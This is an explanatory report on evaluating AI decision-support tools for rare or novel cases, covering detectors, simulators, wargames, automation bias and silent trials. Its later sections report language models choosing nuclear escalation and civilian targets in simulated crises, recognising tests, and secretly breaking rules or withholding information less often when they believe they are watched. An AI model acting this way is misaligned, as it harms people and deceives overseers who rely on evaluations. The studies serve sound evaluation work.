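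*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions, adding a point for each correct answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving none for an abstention. Scores run from −100 to 100. At first, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the top scores are now 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. Much of this progress may come from better knowledge rather than better abstention. Fable 5.1 answers 67% of questions correctly, so if the scoring has not changed, it gets about 24% wrong and declines only about 9%. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, the very small MiniCPM5-1B answers only 1% wrongly and declines the rest, the lowest rate of any model, but a model can do well on that measure just by declining nearly everything.

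### Detecting rare novel cases

Some developers add a separate detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. If 20 of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar cases, a detector that catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary patients would flag 16 unfamiliar cases and 499 ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
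| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

Only 3% of the flags are correct, and the detector misses four novel patients. It would still look good in a research paper, because its AUROC would be about 0.96 if its scores followed bell curves of equal width for novel and ordinary patients.

Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the novel patients. The hospital also can't learn much from the total number of flags. It would expect 500 with no novel patients, and chance alone often moves that number by about 20, more than the 15 extra flags here. In an epidemic with 2,000 novel patients, the detector would raise about 2,000 flags, 80% of them correct. The hospital would then notice that something had changed, although 400 novel patients would still go unflagged. These figures assume a 5% false alarm rate, which a harmless change such as a new scanner could raise.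 They also don't account for whether staff would keep checking flags that are usually wrong.

### Whether detectors work on other kinds of novelty

Researchers can't collect examples of diseases that don't exist yet, so they test detectors on inputs chosen to represent novelty. For example, they might train a model on one set of images and check whether the detector flags images from another. The result depends on which images they choose, because a detector that flags obviously different images can still miss subtly different ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that most methods did significantly better as the content of the images became less like the training data. A new disease that resembles a known one may therefore be harder to detect than the examples in many tests.

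*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tested recent detectors of unfamiliar cases on five types of shift and found that they were unreliable and often missed types that earlier research had neglected. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detection methods on 14 medical imaging datasets. Methods designed for everyday photographs often failed on medical images, and methods that used the model's internal features did consistently better than those that used only its outputs. A hospital should therefore not rely on a detector's published score on everyday photographs.

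Evidence also suggests that some detectors transfer well. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), standard detectors for a small image benchmark had high AUROCs on several types of unfamiliar image, although their scores did not reliably distinguish between the types. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of a language model's wrong answers on one set of questions and tested it on others. Its AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when it used only the question, and higher when it also used the answer. But moving between sets of questions is a milder change than many that a hospital or military staff would face.

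A related approach uses unlabelled new data to predict how accurate a model will be after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 models. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial image corruption, but not for all the complex shifts found in practice.

Developers can make their own tests stricter by setting the detector's threshold with some kinds of unfamiliar cases and testing it on others. Suppose a hospital withholds ten lung diseases from a model's training data. For nine of them, the detector flags 80% of patients as unfamiliar, but for the tenth it flags only 20%. The average across the diseases, 74%, hides the poor result, so the hospital should report each disease separately and ask doctors why the tenth was so hard to detect. If its scans look like those of a common disease, the detector could miss a new disease for the same reason.

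## Simulations and wargames

Records contain few or no examples of mid-air collisions, once-in-a-millennium heatwaves or nuclear crises. An evaluator can create such events in a simulator, a computer model that generates a situation, passes it to the system and calculates what happens after the system responds. The result applies to the real world only if the simulator includes the causes that matter and the system behaves in the simulator as it would in use.

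### Searching for rare failures

Developers extensively tested ACAS X, a decision-support system for pilots, in simulation. The system tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Testers mainly count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

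To generate realistic aircraft encounters, researchers fitted a statistical model to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The model draws starting positions and speeds for two aircraft, then their changes of course over time. The simplest test is to draw encounters at random and count the near-collisions. But *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that if one encounter in a billion ends in a near-collision, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulations.

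Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and corrects the estimate with importance weights. In a hypothetical example, the other aircraft turns suddenly in one encounter in 10,000. The system fails in 1% of those encounters and in no others, so its true failure rate is one in a million. Random sampling would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 failures. The tester instead simulates 20,000 encounters, half of them with a sudden turn, and also gets about 100 failures. Sudden turns are 5,000 times as common in this sample as in reality, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weighted failures add up to about 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 encounters gives an estimate of about one in a million.

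The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. The 10,000 encounters without a sudden turn produced no failures, but by the rule of three this rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If the system also fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, its true failure rate is about 11 times the estimate, and the test has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failure scenarios instead of estimating how often failures occur. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. A learning algorithm controls the chance events in the simulator, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. It gains points if the aircraft nearly collide and otherwise loses points in proportion to the distance between them. It also loses points for each unlikely event.

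The penalty for an event is based on the logarithm of its probability, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A near-collision that requires three independent events, each with a 10% chance, has a total penalty of 6.9. One that requires a single event with a 0.01% chance has a penalty of 9.2. The algorithm therefore ranks the three-event path higher, since it is ten times as likely. Without the penalty, the algorithm would mostly find freak accidents, because almost any system fails if another aircraft swerves into its path at the last moment.

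Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X in parallel with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, to find encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Developers can use these examples to decide what to fix, but the search cannot prove that no other failures exist. Overall, ACAS X had fewer near-collisions than TCAS. The reduction ranged from 17% to 54% depending on which of three sets of simulated encounters the testers used, even though the two systems were the same each time.

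### Simulating extreme heatwaves

A tester who doesn't know which early weather patterns lead to an extreme heatwave can't make those patterns more common, but can use rare-event sampling. The tester starts many runs of a physics-based climate model and, at intervals, stops those that look unlikely to produce such a heatwave and copies those that look likely to. The copies share the statistical weight of the original run, which keeps the final probabilities correct.

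Telling early which runs are promising is difficult. The usual rule favours runs that are already hot, but a run's current temperature can be a poor guide to a heatwave several weeks away. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a fast AI weather model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model. They used its forecasts, rather than current temperatures, to decide which of 400 PlaSim runs to copy, a method they call AI+RES.

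PlaSim needs so little compute that researchers could run it 50,000 times and check the results against a very large random sample. AI+RES gave accurate frequencies for week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, including those that occur once in 50,000 years. With the same number of runs as AI+RES, random sampling was accurate only up to heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years. The usual rule wrongly implied that heatwaves could hardly get worse than those expected once a century.

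When Lancelin and colleagues used the AI model alone to simulate 50,000 summers, it gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. In AI+RES, the AI model only helps choose which runs to copy, and the physics model produces the weather, so a poor AI forecast wastes computing time but does not bias the probabilities.

A weather service could use the resulting heatwaves to test a forecasting system on events far beyond the historical record. The frequencies are accurate for PlaSim's simulated climate, but Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how closely PlaSim's extremes match real ones.

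### Simulated hospitals

Medical tests of language models often present a complete written case. In 2026, Luo and colleagues from Seoul National University Hospital and Harvard introduced the Clinical Environment Simulator, which simulates several hours in an emergency department. According to *Asclepius* (2026), which uses the simulator to test AI agents, patients arrive at different times, their vital signs keep changing, and test results come back after a delay. Each patient has a hidden threshold for deterioration. The model under test reads the records and gives orders through an interface like a hospital's. A second language model then scores it from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and where it sends each patient next.

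A simulator with several patients tests skills that a written case leaves out, such as noticing that a waiting patient has become more urgent than the current one. However, the model gives the orders itself in this simulator. To test a decision-support system, the simulator would also need doctors who sometimes reject the system's advice or read it too late.

Using a language model as the examiner is another weakness. *MentalHospital* (2026), which describes a psychiatry simulator, reports that a general-purpose language model's scores had an accuracy of only 22.5% and an average error of 0.875 points, measured against experts' scores. A specially trained examiner agreed with the experts much more closely. Emergency medicine may be easier to score than psychiatry, but an evaluator should check the examiner's scores against doctors' scores before relying on it.

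Simulated patients have limits too. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), the small language model GPT-4o-mini plays the patient and supplies the examination results, so the simulated illness is only as realistic as the text that model produces. *CP-Env* (2025) bases its patients on detailed cases from medical journals, which ties them to real illnesses but limits them to ones doctors have already described.

Other simulations model the flow of work in a hospital. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 30 patients a day, six of whom have sepsis, but staff have time to check only 15. If they check patients in no particular order, they reach about three of the six. If an epidemic doubles the number of patients both with and without sepsis, staff who can still check only 15 reach about three of the 12 who have sepsis. A hospital can calculate this without having had such an epidemic, but it can't learn it from the tool's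 AUROC.

*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review, found 886 studies of decision-support systems from the past three decades, of which fewer than 3% simulated the path of patients through care. It examined 21 simulation studies in detail. Nineteen measured effects on patients, but none measured effects on clinicians, such as burnout. Five used clinician factors as inputs, for example the probability that a clinician sees an alert and follows it. If doctors follow 80% of alerts in the simulation but 40% in the hospital, the benefit may be only half as large as predicted. The review searched its databases in May 2023, so it misses the recent simulators built around language models.

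### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can play a doctor in a simulated hospital or a political leader in a simulated crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

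Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which moved it one to three steps closer to all-out nuclear war.

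Payne reports tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited attacks on military targets, in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

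| Share of the model's games | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both by accident) |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high because they include every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats.

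The scenario also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have considered it cautious. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the storyline.

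The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tests the advice models give instead of having them play a game. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built it with the company Scale AI. It has 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers swapped the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 observations, or about 166 per scenario.

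When the only choice in CSIS's benchmark was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Both were more likely to recommend escalation when advising France and the United Kingdom than when advising the other countries compared. These are old models. Few such questions have an agreed right answer, so the benchmark can show that two models would advise a government differently, but not which advice is better.

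The law of armed conflict provides a clearer standard because it forbids attacks on civilian objects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choosing military actions. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90.

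The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. In Drinkall's tests, the average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test with a single question could have understated the problem. Drinkall tested general-purpose models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

### What the nuclear games measure

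A game's rules and prompts can produce the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Models that escalated under these conditions may simply have been playing the game well.

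Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a further explanation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which deals far more with threats and resolve than with de-escalation or accepting defeat. To deter opponents, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and models learn from those statements too. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

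That is a strong objection to using the games to predict the course of a war. It matters less for testing a decision-support system, because a buyer needs to know the model's tendencies wherever they come from. If a model recommends escalation because of the books it was trained on, a commander still receives that recommendation.

In reply to the charge that prompting explains the results, Payne notes that each model played both sides and that the models behaved very differently under the same conditions. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns.

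The scenario therefore cannot explain all the results. The games are reasonable evidence that some models escalate more readily than others, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate of nuclear use. The 95% rate might fall sharply if every nuclear strike brought retaliation that made the attacker lose the game. Payne could test this by running the same models under that rule. The study also did not include human players, who might have escalated under the original rule too.

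### Whether the simulator contains the right causes

In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots followed every instruction perfectly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. It therefore could not produce a near-collision in which a pilot ignored an instruction or obeyed an air traffic controller instead. A tester can add such pilots to the simulator, but has to find out how common they are.

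Developers can check parts of a simulator without waiting for the rare event it models. While developing the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft, always at a safe distance, and used the data to correct the simulator. Airline pilots later used the system in ordinary operations for nine months, which revealed that its alerts and tracking needed further changes. Such flights show how aircraft, sensors and pilots respond, all of which affect near-collisions. There may be too little traffic data for new types of aircraft, in which case modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

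A hospital can simulate an epidemic using its own measurements of how long blood tests take and how many patients a nurse can see in an hour. But it has to guess the symptoms of a disease that does not exist yet, so the simulation is a better test of whether staff could handle the tool's alerts than of whether the tool would recognise the disease.

Crisis simulators are the hardest to check because they depend most on how leaders would respond to a nuclear attack by another nuclear power, and no such attack has ever happened. An evaluator can vary the assumed response and see whether the system's advice stays sensible, but cannot tell which assumption is closest to the truth.

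A failure in a simulator is usually more informative than a success, because a success is evidence only about the dangers that the simulator includes. Developers can examine a failure, ask experts whether it could really happen, and fix it if so.

### Whether the system behaves as it would in use

A fixed sepsis formula gives a simulated patient the same score as a real patient with the same measurements, but a language model responds to everything in its prompt, which may include signs that the situation is not real. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, even a perfect simulator will produce misleading results.

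In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models did better on transcripts of AI systems carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which suggests that they may also recognise simulated hospitals and crises as tests. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

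*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers checked whether models would secretly break rules, for example by withholding information from their users. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models broke the rules less often if it included a statement that they were in a test and more often if it didn't. The study used models that are now more than a year old, so an evaluator would need to repeat these checks on a current one.

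Payne's records contain a similar sign from one game, in which Claude justified an aggressive opening by writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude was clearly responding to the wording of an exercise, since a leader in a real crisis has no scenario to consult. The remark does not prove that Claude would have acted differently if it had believed the crisis was real.

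The direction of the error is also hard to predict. A model that recognises a test of rule-breaking tends to look safer than it is, but recognising a wargame could make it more aggressive, because a nuclear strike in a game harms nobody. So an evaluator can't correct the result by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

A model's role can alter its behaviour even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested. The models in Payne's study played national leaders with assigned personalities, including one described as "cunning" and "dramatic", and competed to win. A decision-support system would more likely summarise intelligence and list options for an officer. Evaluators should test it in that role, with the same instructions, documents and software that the staff will use.

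To measure how recognising a test changes a model's advice, the evaluator can present the same crisis twice, once labelled as an exercise and once as an ordinary request from a staff officer with realistic documents. If the advice differs, exercise results are a poor guide to the model's advice in use. If the advice is the same, the label may have no effect, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

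## Experiments with the people who will use the tool

Hospitals and armed forces count on a person to catch a system's errors, especially on unusual cases. Before release, an evaluator can test whether users catch errors by giving them a series of cases with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

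A system can also mislead people by raising no alarm. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A tool that flags nothing because it doesn't recognise a new disease may mislead its users in the same way.

Teaching users about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Another experiment found that wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Some of what looks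 like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

### The Ohio State study

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each participant reviewed the patient details, vital signs and laboratory results from ten past intensive-care cases, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

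Participants worked with four versions of the display: one without AI, one with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, one with AI annotations marking relevant data, and one with both. The predictions ranged from very accurate to very misleading. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey et al., AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with having no AI, participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

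These percentages describe changes in how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, participants gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, with other patients rated slightly higher than emergencies.

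The participants had the evidence they needed to reject the bad predictions. The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses judged easily on their own, but when those cases came with a misleading prediction, the nurses got them wrong too. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

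Nearly all the participants were students, so the study is better evidence about new nurses than about experienced ones. The mammography experiment suggests that experience would reduce the effect but not remove it.

### Testing people and algorithm together

Morey and his colleagues propose Joint Activity Testing. The evaluator gives users a range of difficult cases, including some where the algorithm does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it does badly, and reports the users' performance on each group separately.

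Separate reporting matters because an average can hide the losses. Suppose nine in ten predictions are of the best kind, which produce a gain of 60%, and one in ten is of the worst kind, which produce a loss of 108%. The average is a gain of about 43%, although the nurses do worse than chance on a tenth of their patients. If conditions change and more predictions become misleading, the average gain shrinks, and it disappears once misleading predictions make up about 36% of the total.

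The method is especially useful when conditions in use will differ from those in the test, because an evaluator can't know which novel cases will arise but can find out how users respond to a confident wrong answer, whatever caused it. The Ohio State result may still be an imperfect guide to novel cases, because the nurses could have judged many of the misleading cases well without help. With a new disease, a nurse who distrusts the prediction may be unable to make a better one.

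Morey and his colleagues also warn against treating a system as safe once its developers have fixed every failure found in testing, because no test covers every situation. They recommend that evaluations focus on helping users recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

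On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

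This pattern gives some reason to hope that people will help on novel cases, where the AI may be weaker than they are. But the evidence comes from comparing tasks, and in each task people could learn whether they were generally better than the AI. That is different from the situation of a doctor using a tool that is usually right, who has to notice when a particular patient is an exception.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 420 papers) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, from the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone). The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers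 at each stage, but the overall pattern is more credible because it matches the results from the older, almost entirely separate set of studies.

In a trial described by Sánchez, fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with a larger improvement over people alone in the 2026 analysis.

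A hospital may have to keep a doctor in charge for legal or ethical reasons. The relevant comparison is then with doctors alone, and it is favourable on average. But the averages don't show what happens in the unusual cases that the doctor is there to catch.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on cases that resembled the AI's training data and cases that did not. For example, a model trained only on older defendants might have to make predictions about younger ones. In two tasks, which used different datasets, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged ten cases of each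 kind.

| Accuracy | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, ICPSR data | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Defendants, COMPAS data | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, in large part because the AI itself was less accurate. People with assistance roughly matched the AI in the defendant tasks, but they did not do significantly better than it in any task.

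In the ICPSR task, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases. The evidence for this was weaker in the COMPAS task, and there was no such difference in the profession task for people who saw the AI's predictions. Liu and colleagues take the defendant results as a sign that people may be better at detecting AI mistakes on unfamiliar cases. However, agreement in the ICPSR task also fell among participants who never saw any AI predictions. They had no predictions to rely on, so their own judgements must have differed more from the model's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people adjust their reliance when a case is unfamiliar to the tool.

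More recent experiments, which did not vary familiarity, also found that people are poor at telling good advice from bad. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving reasoning puzzles agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers when a language model explained them, but recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. When they saw the AI's probability instead of an explanation, they agreed with fewer correct answers (75.8%) and recovered from more wrong ones (37.5%). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that when people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing how the experiment presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

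### Calculating the value of human review

A buyer can combine the system's error rate with the users' habits to estimate how many errors will remain. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its wrong answers that users override, and f the share of its right answers that they override. For a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one,

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

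Suppose a tool is wrong on 10% of ordinary cases and 60% of novel ones, and users override 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Ordinary | Novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tool's errors | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Errors that users correct | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Errors that users introduce | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Final errors | 135 (15%) | 40 (40%) | 175 (17.5%) |

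Human review prevents 20 errors on novel cases but adds 45 on ordinary ones, so total errors rise from 150 to 175. Review is still worthwhile if an error on a novel case does more than 2.25 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary case. It also reduces total errors if more than 20% of cases are novel, as they might be in an epidemic.

The results are much worse if users can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If they overrode 16% of both, they would correct 24 errors and introduce 136, leaving 262 errors in total. Encouraging users to be more sceptical would make this worse, because most of the answers they rejected would be right.

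A reliable warning that a case is unfamiliar would help more. If users accepted every answer on ordinary cases and reviewed only the novel ones, there would be 130 errors in total. But existing detectors often miss novel cases or raise many false alarms.

### Advice in a crisis

Christopher Whyte, a security researcher, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, and with AI that had authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without AI.

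The second result could be reassuring, since an AI adviser did not seem to disrupt normal decision-making. But it could also mean that professionals take no special care with an unfamiliar adviser. The experiment compared roles for the AI, so a separate test is needed to find out what professionals do when its advice is wrong.

An undergraduate thesis tested this with 113 people, most of whom had no relevant expertise. They faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a nuclear attack and recommended striking first.

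In the final scenario, which was always a false alarm, 31.4% of participants whose AI adviser had been reliable until then launched a nuclear strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an adviser. Among participants whose AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1% launched a strike. This suggests that showing users a failure during training could reduce automation bias. However, the experiment didn't test whether users who had seen the AI fail would also have ignored a correct warning. The groups were small, and none received the same advice from a human.

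### Loss of skill after regular use

Users who can catch a tool's errors at first may get worse at catching them after months of relying on the tool. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel.

A Polish study looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

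A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Polyp found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
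| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial is evidence against a large, general loss of skill but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Its measure also left out the smallest growths, where such software has brought much of its benefit. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it.

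A test before release can't measure a change that takes months. In the worked example, if the share of wrong answers that users override fell from 40% to 30%, total errors would rise from 175 to 190, and errors on novel cases from 40 to 46. A buyer can allow for this by repeating the calculation with lower override rates, and can later test how users handle cases without the tool.

### Why experiments may misstate reliance in use

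Participants usually spend an hour or less with a tool, while a nurse may use one for years. Long experience could make users trust a good tool more than participants do, but it could also teach them where the tool is weak. The ten cases in the Ohio State study are too few to reveal either effect.

Tools in experiments also make far more mistakes than most tools in use. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. Users who notice frequent errors may become suspicious, as participants in the nuclear experiment did after a single obvious failure. If so, experiments understate automation bias in ordinary work, where the tool may be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake.

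The lack of real consequences could have the opposite effect. A participant who can't harm anyone has less reason to check a doubtful answer, and often can't examine the patient again or ask a colleague. But staff on a busy ward have less time to check and face more interruptions than people in a quiet experiment. Nobody can say in advance which influence is stronger.

Researchers use high error rates because experiments with rare errors require many more judgements. To observe 250 responses to wrong advice, they need about 830 judgements if the tool is wrong 30% of the time, but 25,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. At 200 cases per person, the second experiment would need 125 participants, and each would see only about two errors. A smaller experiment can compare a group whose tool errs in 30% of cases with a group whose tool errs in 5%. If the second group catches a smaller share of the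 errors, people will probably catch an even smaller share in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

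## Silent trials and controlled trials

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends that hospitals introduce a new tool in three stages. They first run the tool on current patients without showing staff the output, then show the output to a few users, and finally run a randomised trial comparing patients treated with and without the tool.

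### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the tool processes live cases but has no influence on anyone's care. The hospital:

1. connects the tool to its live records, so that the tool receives each measurement when it would in ordinary use;
2. locks the model and its alert threshold, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing early results;
3. stores each output, with the time, where the treating staff can't see it;
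4. waits for the patients' outcomes and compares them with the stored outputs;
5. proceeds, repairs the tool or stops, according to limits it set in advance.

For example, a hospital might require a sepsis tool to catch 75% of cases with no more than 20 alerts a day, and to have all its essential inputs for 98% of patients. Without such requirements, a hospital that has already paid for a tool may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

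*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. In the trial, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as blocked.

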